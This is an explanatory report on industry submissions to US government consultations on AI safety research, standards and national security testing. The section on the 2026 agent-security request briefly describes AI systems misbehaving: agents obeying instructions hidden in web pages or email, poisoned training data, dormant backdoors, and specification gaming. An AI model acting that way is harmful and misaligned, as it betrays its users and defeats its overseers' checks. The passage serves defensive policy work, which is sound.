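# Industry submissions to government consultations on AI safety research, international standards and national security testing

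## How governments ask for advice on AI, and which industry bodies answer

Governments often ask the public for advice before they settle a policy on artificial intelligence. They publish a call with a deadline, and anyone may send a written answer, known as a submission or a comment. Companies that build AI systems and the associations that represent them answer these calls. Much of what they write concerns copyright, electricity or exports. A smaller part concerns the safety and security of the most capable models, mainly research into AI safety and security, international technical standards, and government tests of whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

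### Requests for information and proposed rules

A US agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally follow the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes the proposed rule, gives the public time to comment, considers the comments, and then issues the final rule with a statement of its reasons. Courts have held that it must also answer significant comments, roughly those that would give a reason to change the rule if they were right. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a judge can throw it out if the agency ignored an important objection. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against the US car safety regulator, which had scrapped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags without considering whether to require airbags alone.

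A request for information (RFI) comes much earlier and binds the agency to much less. The agency has not yet proposed a rule and is asking what it should do. Officials may read the answers as closely as they like, and no general law obliges them to reply or to explain why they took up one suggestion and dropped another. There is also little for a court to review, because judges look at final agency action, meaning decisions with legal consequences, and an RFI has none. A respondent who feels ignored has to wait until an agency turns the resulting policy into a rule or an order, and then challenge that.

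Respondents to a British government consultation have legal protection that an American request for information (RFI) does not offer. British courts will review a consultation even when no rule is being proposed, and they expect ministers to consult while they can still change their minds and to weigh the answers conscientiously. In 2007 the High Court found a consultation on new nuclear power stations unlawful on such grounds.

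### The request of February 2025

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) called for advice on 6 February, through the coordination office of NITRD, the federal programme for networking and computing research. Its *Request for Information* (2025), published in the Federal Register, listed about twenty topics, including chips, data centres, "technical and safety standards", national security and international collaboration, and invited answers on any other AI policy topic. Each person or institution could send one response of up to fifteen pages, by email or post.

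OSTP told respondents that the plan was meant to sustain America's "AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Anyone who wanted stricter rules was therefore writing to an office that had already said it preferred fewer. This may have influenced submissions that present a safety measure as a way to stay ahead of China.

Two of the conditions matter for tracing a submission's influence. Respondents had to include a statement that the government could reuse their text "without attribution", so a passage in the plan that resembles a company's letter carries no credit, whether or not it came from that letter. They also had to leave out confidential business information, so a developer had to use another route to tell officials what it knew about its unreleased models but could not publish. OSTP promised only to take the responses "into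 consideration".

The call closed on 15 March, a little over five weeks after it opened. The White House (2025) later gave the period as seven weeks, which is correct only if counted from the executive order. NITRD (2025) dates the publication of the responses to 24 April. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* gives a final count of 10,068, most of them from private individuals.

Reports from March 2025 give a lower number. A bulletin from the law firm Mintz is titled *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*. *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, cites the Federal Register's website for a count of more than 8,700 as of 18 March. None of the comments were public yet because officials had to review them first. NITRD's count of 10,068 excluded duplicates and off-topic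 answers, so the raw intake must have been higher still. The likeliest explanation for the gap is how the website counted comments. The Federal Register (2025) page for a later request shows a tally of comments received at Regulations.gov, the government's online portal, but OSTP had told people to send comments for the AI Action Plan by email or post. If the March counter worked the same way, it would have missed some of those submissions.

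On 29 April the Federal Register (2025) published another call for advice, on the government's strategic plan for AI research. NITRD said it would also consider the Action Plan responses, so companies that had asked for research funding in March did not need to repeat the request.

The White House released the 28-page plan on 23 July 2025. The IAPP's *AI in every home* describes it as an advisory document without force of law or direct authority over federal agencies. Trump issued three executive orders alongside it that do bind agencies, but they are about "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI technology rather than model testing.

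### Who answers, and who pays them

The best-known submissions came from individual developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and IBM. A developer pays for its own submission and answers to its own investors. It knows more than any outsider about its own models, including what its staff found when they tested them and what it costs to guard them against theft. On most other questions it speaks as a business with products to sell. Google, for example, runs a large cloud computing service. According to a summary in the law and policy journal Just Security, Google complained in its submission that export rules on AI chips would place "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers.

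The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a joint body for a handful of such companies. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *FMF Response* (2025), submitted on 14 March, describes the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit and names its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum works mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks, and it can draw on technical staff at all six firms. It asked the government for measurement science, common standards and voluntary testing. The Forum can vouch for the views its six competing members share, but it does not speak for xAI, which also builds frontier models, and it has an obvious reason to stay quiet where its members disagree.

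The broad trade associations, which are funded mostly by dues, have many more members and know much less about how frontier models work internally. BSA represents companies that sell software to other businesses, TechNet represents technology executives, the US Chamber of Commerce represents firms of every size and trade, and the Business Roundtable consists of the chief executives of large American companies. Many of these members buy AI rather than build it. Their associations can report credibly on the cost of complying with a rule and on the effects of rules that differ between states. The Business Roundtable's submission, for example, drew on its members' experience with state privacy laws. But these associations have no first-hand evidence on whether a model could help design a pathogen. Associations from particular trades also responded, and tended to recommend arrangements their own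 industries already had. The American Bankers Association offered bank supervision as a model for other industries.

Venture capital firms make up a smaller group. They raise money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy people, buy stakes in young companies, and profit when those companies grow. Andreessen Horowitz, the best known of those that responded, presents itself as a voice for start-ups, or "little tech". It can speak with some authority about how a reporting duty would affect a company of twenty people. But it is less independent of the large developers than "little tech" suggests, because its investments include xAI.

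Some respondents come from outside the AI industry. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security do policy research. The Center for Democracy & Technology campaigns on civil liberties, the Center for AI Policy campaigns on catastrophic risks, and MITRE runs research centres for the federal government. The News/Media Alliance is a trade association, but it represents publishers, who want AI companies to pay for the articles they train on. Respondents from outside the industry may still receive money from it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, for example, has long accepted donations from technology companies.

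These groups overlap, which favours large firms. OSTP asked each institution for a single response, but a company could also speak through every association it belonged to, while a citizen or a small start-up would usually have been heard once. Google, for example, sent its own submission and backed the Forum's.

### Testing, standards and the agencies in charge of them

National security testing checks whether a model could materially help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attack. A tester might ask the model for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and have biologists judge whether the answers would help a novice more than a search engine could. For cyber risks, the tester can have the model attack a simulated network and record how far it gets. Developers train their public models to refuse such requests, which hides what the models can do,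 so they often give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing before public release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

A technical standard is a written specification for making, measuring or managing something, which a committee of experts agrees on. Companies mostly follow standards by choice, although a law or a contract can make one compulsory by referring to it, and so firms take trouble over what goes into them. One that came up in the 2025 submissions is ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. It does not tell a tester how to measure whether a model is dangerous. Methods for that are still in flux: in November 2026 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor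 told the Associated Press, for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that there was no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves.)

In the United States this work belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress founded it in 1901 to maintain standards such as weights and measures. It keeps the official time with atomic clocks and is widely credited with setting the country's data encryption standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). NIST advises and measures but does not regulate companies. Its best-known publication on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance, and many of the organisations that answered the 2025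 request asked the government to keep it.

NIST's testing centre for AI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and it still had that name when the submissions of March 2025 arrived. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role more or less unchanged. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. By 12 October the press was using a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), for instance in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White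 House*. The National's headline refers to a different body, a consortium of outside organisations that NIST convenes, which dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026.

The centre has worked by agreement with developers under all three of its names. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks making voluntary agreements with companies, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, helping with voluntary standards, and assessing foreign models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had not seen.

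CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but it is much larger. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller gap, with UK AISI having almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. It also notes that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their 2026 models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

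## The joint industry position: measurement science, common standards and voluntary testing

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum sell competing products and disagree publicly about regulation, so their joint requests are a fair guide to what rival developers can all accept. The Forum's submission on the AI Action Plan is under 1,000 words long and covers research, international standards and national security testing.

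### Research: measurement, risk management and experts

The Forum first asked the government to keep investing in AI metrology, or measurement science, the study of how to test AI systems so that the results are valid, repeatable and comparable. It said this was needed because the field is young and many questions about testing advanced models remain open. It suggested that NIST and the Department of Energy's national laboratories do the work.

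For example, suppose two developers each report that their model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. If one gave its model a single attempt and the other allowed ten attempts and a web search, the scores are not comparable. An official also could not tell from either score whether the model would help a novice in a real laboratory.

A better argument for public money than the Forum's is that test methods are close to a public good. One firm's use of a method does not prevent others from using it, and once the method is published, rivals can use it for free. Suppose a reliable test costs $12 million to develop and would save each of six developers $5 million. The total saving would be $30 million, so the test is worth building. But a developer acting alone would spend $12 million to save $5 million, and each would rather wait for another to go first. A government can justify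 the expense because it counts the benefit to everyone, including the public, who would suffer most of the harm from an attack.

A public laboratory also has no models to sell. A developer that designs its own test has a reason to choose one its model will pass, and customers and foreign governments know this.

The free-rider part of the argument is weaker for six firms than for sixty, because six can more easily share the cost. In the example, each would pay $2 million and still gain more than it spent. The firms already share some costs this way. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since its founding nearly three years earlier. That is roughly what CAISI has to spend in a single year. The case for public funding therefore rests mainly on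 independence, and on developers outside the Forum who would use its methods without paying. That case also settles only who should pay for the methods. The Forum did not discuss the fact that it gives no reason to let a developer decline a test once the test exists, or that the government could recover its costs by charging developers a fee.

Its second research request was for risk management processes, meaning agreed procedures for modelling threats, evaluating models against them and reducing the dangers found. Threat modelling means working out who might attack, what they would need, and at which step a model could help them. A test score is of little use until somebody has decided how to respond to a bad one. If every developer decides this alone, a cautious company that delays a release loses ground to a rival with a looser rule. A common process reduces that disadvantage, but a voluntary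 one cannot remove it because the rival may ignore it.

The Forum also asked the administration to bring in experts on the risks themselves. Machine-learning engineers usually need biologists with laboratory experience to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work or would fail at a step that looks trivial on paper. Biologists who have studied weapons often work for the government as employees or contractors.

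### International standards and foreign testing institutes

To support its case on standards, the Forum cited Trump's own executive order of February 2019 on American leadership in AI. It said the United States should develop and champion science-based standards that balance innovation with safeguards for high-risk uses. It argued that American leadership would reduce "fragmentation" and encourage governments to align on practices that reflect democratic values.

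A company that sells the same model in dozens of countries benefits from a test that all of them accept, because it only has to run the test once. If the UK, Japan and the EU each require a different test for the same danger, the company has to do the work three times and may launch late in two of the three markets. A standard written under American leadership is also likely to resemble what American developers already do, which is an advantage for them that the Forum did not mention.

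The Forum then asked for closer work with foreign agencies that evaluate advanced models, including UK AISI. It expected this to help American companies deploy their systems securely abroad and to build trust in them there. It also hoped the agencies could work together to find gaps in the evidence and develop better safeguards. The reasoning about shared costs applies to governments too, because American scientists can use a method that British scientists have validated instead of starting again.

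Oddly, the Forum's submission names the British institute but not the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The only American body it mentions is NIST. Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January, and the Forum may have thought it wiser to defend the US institute's work without naming it.

### Voluntary testing by government experts

The Forum's third group of requests was for national security testing programmes, voluntary for developers, in which government experts would evaluate models before and after release. It reasoned that the government has "unique expertise and intelligence" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and that the methods for testing models against those threats are changing fast.

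This is the Forum's strongest argument, because developers cannot solve the problem with money. A company can hire virologists, but it cannot buy intelligence reports on which groups are looking for which materials, or on where earlier plots went wrong. The government also classifies much of what is known about designing nuclear weapons, so a company working from public sources cannot write a proper answer key for a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge. Agencies have this information but lack the unreleased models and the engineers who know how to get the best performance out of them. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quoted a statement in 2026 that made the same point, describing the expertise as "uniquely held" by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with.

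The Forum did not explain why testing should continue after release. Later testing is useful because users find new ways around a model's safeguards, and other companies connect the model to tools its developer never tested it with.

It also asked for testbeds at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, which already has secure buildings and staff with security clearances. A testbed is a controlled setting, such as an isolated copy of a computer network, where testers can let a model attempt something harmful without hurting anyone.

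Finally, the Forum wanted national security agencies to keep sharing information about AI risks. Different departments hold knowledge of nuclear, biological and cyber threats, and a developer would otherwise have to deal with each separately. The Forum cited recent national security memorandums on AI, the best known of which Biden had signed in October 2024. It also argued that with more capacity for testing, the government could learn how adversaries might use foreign models, a point more likely to appeal to Trump's advisers.

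### Why six competitors agree on this list

The submission proposes no duty to test and no penalty for refusing. The Forum did not say who should see the results, whether to publish them, or what should happen if a model does badly. It did not name a sum of money. It used the word "continue" in three of its requests, for research, testing and coordination between agencies, and in its last sentence it offered to support the government's "continued efforts".

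In March 2025, nobody outside the administration knew how much of the government's existing work would survive, so asking it to continue that work was a real request. Miller (2025), writing for Politico in *BSA Recommends Strengthening AI Governance, Investment in AI R&D* as the deadline approached, reviewed a batch of company and trade-group proposals. Nearly half of them, including those from Anthropic and Google, urged Trump to keep some role for NIST.

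The Forum's six members wanted different things, and a joint body can only sign what none of its members will veto. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the submissions closely, including those of all six members. Meta opposed export controls on open model weights, the trained numbers that anyone can download and run. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain weights, and said the government should require tests where there is evidence of critical risk. Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted federal preemption, a national law that displaces state laws on the same matter. The Forum's text leaves out all of these positions and lists public services that would help all six firms about equally and cost them little.

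The Forum's legal position also gives it reason to use general language. It has the tax status of a trade association but, as Meserole notes, a policy against lobbying. Competition law also makes rivals careful about what they agree on. An agreement among six developers on when to hold back a product could look like collusion, while a joint request for better measurement is safe.

The list therefore shows that no member regards government work on the science of testing as a threat, as long as participation is voluntary. It is weaker evidence that any member considers that work its top priority.

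### Microsoft and BSA on paying for NIST

Microsoft was more direct about funding in its own submission. In a passage that Carvão and colleagues quote, it wrote that "properly resourcing NIST is vital" if the United States is to keep its lead in the measurement and standards that help people adopt AI. Its argument was about sales rather than catastrophic risk. Microsoft held that wide adoption depends on trust that the technology performs as it should and that organisations can deploy it successfully. Hospitals and banks cannot inspect a large model themselves, but they can rely on a measurement method from an agency that has nothing to sell, and they are more likely to buy if they trust the measurement.

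This makes Microsoft's support for NIST fairly credible, because it follows from the company's own interest and would hold even if fears about weapons proved exaggerated. Microsoft took much the same position under Biden, when it called NIST a "key driver and convener" and asked for more detailed guidance on red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and for progress on evaluation and measurement. But funding for NIST was not its main request in 2025. The passage comes from pages 13 and 14 of the submission, and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) began its summary of the same filing with infrastructure, skills training and access to data.

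In its March submission, BSA (2025) called for a dedicated technical initiative to advance AI science, a larger National AI Research Resource (a programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data), and international standards in line with American priorities. It argued that separate rules from every agency and all fifty states would confuse both developers and buyers, and asked for "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard for AI governance". Measurement science is useful to BSA because a single standard needs an agreed way to check compliance.

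Two months later, BSA responded to the separate call for comments on the government's AI research strategy. BSA (2025) recommended "maintaining a group of personnel focused on advancing AI science" and letting industry lead the development of international standards. *BSA Backs NAIRR, Safety Institute in Comments on Research Strategy* (Mitchell, 2025) described the filing as a call for continued support of the AI Safety Institute. BSA's own list of recommendations omits the institute's name, much as the Forum had done in March. The institute was renamed twelve days after BSA filed.

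Industry groups do sometimes ask the government to fund NIST. In April 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) joined BSA, Amazon, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for AI Safety and others in a letter requesting full funding for NIST's work on AI. Amazon is a member of the Forum, so at least one of the six was willing to ask for funding. The signatories also included groups that want much stricter rules than BSA does.

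### The 2026 request on the security of AI agents

The Forum had a chance to be more specific when CAISI asked its first detailed questions about agents. On 8 January 2026 the centre published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with answers due by 9 March. The request defined an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips the model with tools. The centre sought comments only on systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The request was about protecting agents and the people who rely on them, and it excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

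CAISI set aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software and asked about three kinds of danger that come from the model inside:

- Someone may attack the model through what it reads. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the data used to train the model.
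- Someone may have built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts when the model meets a certain cue.
- A model that nobody has tampered with may still do damage, for instance by fulfilling the letter of its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose, which researchers call specification gaming.

CAISI's questions came in five groups: threats, security practices, methods of assessment, ways to restrict and monitor the environments where agents act, and next steps for government and researchers. Some were practical, such as how far developers had got with undoing an agent's unwanted actions.

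The Frontier Model Forum (2026) submitted a three-page reply on the last day, describing four concerns. The first was "rogue action", meaning harmful or unintended behaviour. It blamed much of this on prompt injection, which it called an unsolved weakness of large language models. The second was the leaking of private data, which is harder to contain when an agent has access to many tools and data sources. The third was tampering with the model during training, which can leave behaviour dormant until an ordinary-looking input triggers it. The fourth was careless configuration, such as deploying an agent without proper authentication, which can let a small manipulation of one prompt grow into a wider breach.

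The Forum argued that ordinary security can control an agent's environment and its access to tools, but was not designed for failures in the model or in the harness, the software built around the model. It therefore wanted to combine deterministic controls with reasoning-based defences. Deterministic controls are fixed rules, such as a block on any payment above a set amount. Reasoning-based defences judge whether an action looks suspicious, often by using a second model.

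It recommended research and guidance in five areas:

- how to grant agents access to tools, and how to limit their privileges
- how several agents can interact securely
- resistance to prompt injection, with adversarial tests in highly realistic production environments
- reliability where the stakes are high
- repeatable methods for measuring reliability and resistance to prompt injection, along with general guidance on running agent evaluations

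The last of these repeats the Forum's 2025 request for measurement science in more detail. The 2025 request was for "rigorous, replicable" research designs and named no attack or property to test, whereas in 2026 the Forum named the attack and described the conditions under which testers should try it. Some items still lacked detail. The entire recommendation on interaction between agents is one sentence observing that it raises new risks and new opportunities for defenders. The Forum again proposed no targets, deadlines or duties.

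Other respondents were more specific. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) surveys more than 80 substantive comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which today's agents do not reach. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, wanted each agent to run in its own virtual machine rather than a container, because containers on one computer share the core of its operating system. Anthropic and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, pointed out in their own filings that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm using access it was properly given. A company filing alone can commit to such details without the agreement of five others, which a joint filing would require.

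The most common position in the docket was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. Wallsten and Oh Lam also place the Forum among those who want at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. That is slightly stronger than the Forum's own request for such controls in combination with reasoning-based defences.

They also warn that voluntary guidance can become hard to ignore. Once NIST publishes a standard, courts may use it to decide whether a company was negligent, agencies may write it into contracts, and insurers may ask about it before they offer cover. If NIST picked one company's system for giving agents verifiable identities, every competitor would have to build around that system. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not see capture of the process as a major danger at present, since the respondents sell many different parts of an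 agent system and no single part is controlled by few enough companies. They found only one respondent, an association of app developers called ACT, that directly raised the effect on competition. A request for common voluntary standards can therefore lead to standards that companies have to follow in practice, and companies with the staff to attend the drafting meetings have more to gain from it than the rest.

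CAISI staff wrote up the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters also largely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to issue guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards. These views closely match the Forum's, but they were too widely shared to credit to the Forum in particular. The document surveys opinion and does not tell developers how to secure an agent. NIST had already announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, three weeks before the comments were due, so it did not wait for them before deciding to work on standards. In June, Meserole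 described NIST guidance on agents as partly "recent" and partly "forthcoming".

### The Forum's view in June 2026

Meserole gave that testimony on 4 June 2026 to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure. By then Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. Meserole said he would not advocate specific policies, because he wanted the Forum to remain a trusted channel of information between the industry and the public.

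His main claim was that nobody should have been surprised. In 2024 an AI agent found and patched one flaw in SQLite, a common database program. In 2025 a Berkeley team used the leading models of the day to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. He saw Mythos and its rivals as a continuation of this trend. The counts support the view that AI was getting better at finding flaws, but they are weak evidence of how quickly, because different teams searched different software with different amounts of effort. The Forum had asked NIST to help produce figures that could be compared over time.

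Meserole concluded that officials had been poorly informed, and most of his suggestions follow from that. He wanted the government to strengthen the voluntary channels that many developers already have with CAISI, and the Forum's own arrangement for sharing threat information among its members, before creating any new institution. Although he said he was refraining from policy preferences, this is one, and it applies the 2025 preference for existing work to a new setting.

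He was more concrete about measurement, asking for harder tests built around realistic attacks and for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Many public cyber benchmarks are close to saturation, meaning that so many models score near the top that the results no longer separate them. On security, he said that new capabilities do not require new practices, which seems at odds with the Forum's statement in March that traditional approaches are insufficient for agents. His account of agent security mostly resolves this, because he held that familiar controls suit the environment and the tools, while the model and its harness can fail in ways those controls were not designed to catch. For riskier uses, he suggested that no single agent should be able to read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world all at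 once, though he admitted that such limits make agents less useful.

In 2026 the Forum's director also asked for legal clarity on two points absent from its 2025 submission. Developers want to know what security information they may share with each other under competition and export law, and when information they give voluntarily to an agency might become public. He said companies needed guidance on disclosure before they handed over more information. The Forum had said nothing in 2025 about publishing test results.

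## The case some developers make for required testing and tighter security

Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum but went further than the Forum in its own submission to the White House. In the ten-page document, which it sent to OSTP on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) argued that the law might one day have to require developers to test their models. Anthropic was among the first technology companies to publish its submission, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025).

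Anthropic made six recommendations, including testing, tighter export controls on chips and 50 more gigawatts of power for the industry. It expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on a complex task for days or weeks. On that timetable, a government that waited for such a system before learning how to test it would start too late.

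### A duty that depends on evidence

Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It added that the government first needed the capacity to produce such evidence and deliberate about it, so in 2025 it asked for that capacity and left the testing requirement for later.

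Anthropic cited its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a sign of where AI capabilities were heading. Its own tests showed that the model had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development, and voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes confirmed this. Anthropic also described its early tests of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. R1 answered most questions about turning biology into a weapon, even when the questioner was openly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 itself had dangerous capabilities, but worried that a later open model might have them and also answer such questions.

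To prepare, Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which the Forum had not mentioned by name, and to build on the institute's agreements with developers. Anthropic (2025) told a House committee that it had signed such an agreement in August 2024, allowing testing before and after release. It wanted NIST to work with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and developers on national security evaluations and a protocol for applying them systematically. Anthropic also asked for computers cleared for classified work, which testers would need because these agencies keep some of the relevant knowledge secret.

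### Protecting model weights from theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards. Anthropic connected this danger to export controls. The United States denies China advanced chips partly to keep Chinese developers from training the best models, but someone who steals a trained model gets the benefit of those chips without buying them.

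Anthropic asked the government for:

- channels through which developers and intelligence agencies could share information about threats, and faster security clearances for industry staff
- NIST standards for the security of the computer clusters that train and run models
- standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while a computer is using them
- purchasing rules that reward suppliers with better security

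Most of this is help for developers, who have an obvious interest in receiving it. There is still a good argument for public involvement, because some attackers work for foreign states and have resources that no company can match. A company that considers only its own losses will also tend to spend too little on security, since the public would bear part of the harm from a stolen model. But the second point also supports a legal duty to protect the weights, which Anthropic did not propose in 2025.

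### Similar requests from outside the industry

Several organisations that don't sell models asked for much the same things. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) called for NIST standards for securing model weights at levels equivalent to SL4 and SL5, the two highest of the RAND Corporation's five security levels, which are designed to withstand attacks by capable states. The Institute also wanted the National Security Agency to write classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the National Nuclear Security Administration to do the same for nuclear ones. *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, asked for better security at the leading developers and for narrow formal standards on how and when they should measure their models.

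In their *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) wanted "AISI or its equivalent" to concentrate on the few biological capabilities that could lead to mass casualties. A meeting of experts had identified seven, including the design of virus subtypes that evade immunity. Hopkins and colleagues reported that AI companies consistently wanted the government to say which biological risks mattered most. Without such guidance, a cautious company might run dozens of expensive tests on minor dangers, and a company with no biologists would not know where to begin.

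Neither group's main recommendations included a legal duty to test. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the testing it wanted as voluntary, and Hopkins and colleagues began with test methods. A developer therefore went further on this point than two organisations that a stricter rule would not have harmed. The two organisations may have asked for less than they wanted because the office they were writing to had said it disliked burdensome requirements.

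Their agreement with Anthropic suggests that its requests were not merely self-serving, but it is not fully independent evidence that the danger was real. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supported its claim that models might soon help novices build biological weapons by quoting documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who judges the evidence, and where it comes from

Anthropic did not define a "critical" risk or name the official who would decide that one existed. It called its model's improvement concerning. Nine days later, Hopkins and colleagues said that available frontier models did not yet have capabilities that could lead to high-consequence biological harm. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was describing the trend and Hopkins and colleagues were describing the current level of danger. But if a duty begins only when there is enough evidence, someone has to decide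 whether the trend or the current level should trigger it.

Waiting for evidence is also awkward because most of it comes from tests. Under a voluntary scheme, careful developers produce findings about their own models, while a careless developer may produce none. Anthropic's submission partly addresses this problem. It cited research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and training data, and predicted that many systems would come to have national security implications. A worrying result from one volunteer could then justify a duty for every developer working at that scale. This is reasonable for dangers that grow predictably with scale, but less useful for a danger peculiar to one company, such as weak safeguards or unusual training data.

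The argument for required testing is strongest for American developers that would otherwise refuse. A requirement would do little about DeepSeek, because American law cannot easily force it to submit a model before release. Officials can download an open foreign model and test it after release, but that requires laboratories and staff, not a new duty on American companies.

### Writing unsound tests into law

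Critics of required testing reply that a law passed before the methods are sound will make bad tests permanent. For example, a legislature might ban any model that scores above 60% on a set of virology questions. If later research showed that models with much higher scores still gave novices no real help in a laboratory, the law would block harmless products until the legislature amended it. A dangerous model could also pass because the questions miss the skill that matters. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said evaluation science was "still in its infancy", and Hopkins and colleagues argued that methods have to come before standards.

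Anthropic has made this objection itself. In an earlier consultation, Anthropic (2023) warned that developers could not yet comply with a rule requiring interpretable models, meaning models whose inner workings people can understand. It also objected to the first version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have created a state regulator for frontier models. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company found the regulator's prescriptive guidance too inflexible for such an early stage, especially because enforcement could begin before any harm had occurred. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that "all these precise tests would be too rigid" and would soon go out of date, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

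One way around the problem is for the law to require testing but let developers choose the test. Anthropic took this approach in 2026, proposing that developers describe their methods and let outside evaluators criticise them publicly. A bad test would then be easier to replace. But developers could again report results that nobody can compare, and a developer could choose a test it expects to pass. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the quality of the evaluators.

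### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic moved towards binding rules in stages. Its July 2025 *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for safety testing but called for transparency standards. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

By June 2026 Anthropic considered the evidence sufficient. In an essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were now "clearly here". He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, with power to block or reverse the release of models that failed to meet high standards.

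Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results and a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to bring in an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report and publish a review of it. Developers would also have to secure their systems, including through regular attempts to break into them, and report the results of those attempts to the government.

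In its 2025 submission, Anthropic had not said what should happen after a bad result. It later suggested fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To guard against overreach, it suggested that the agency could be required to go to court, or allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

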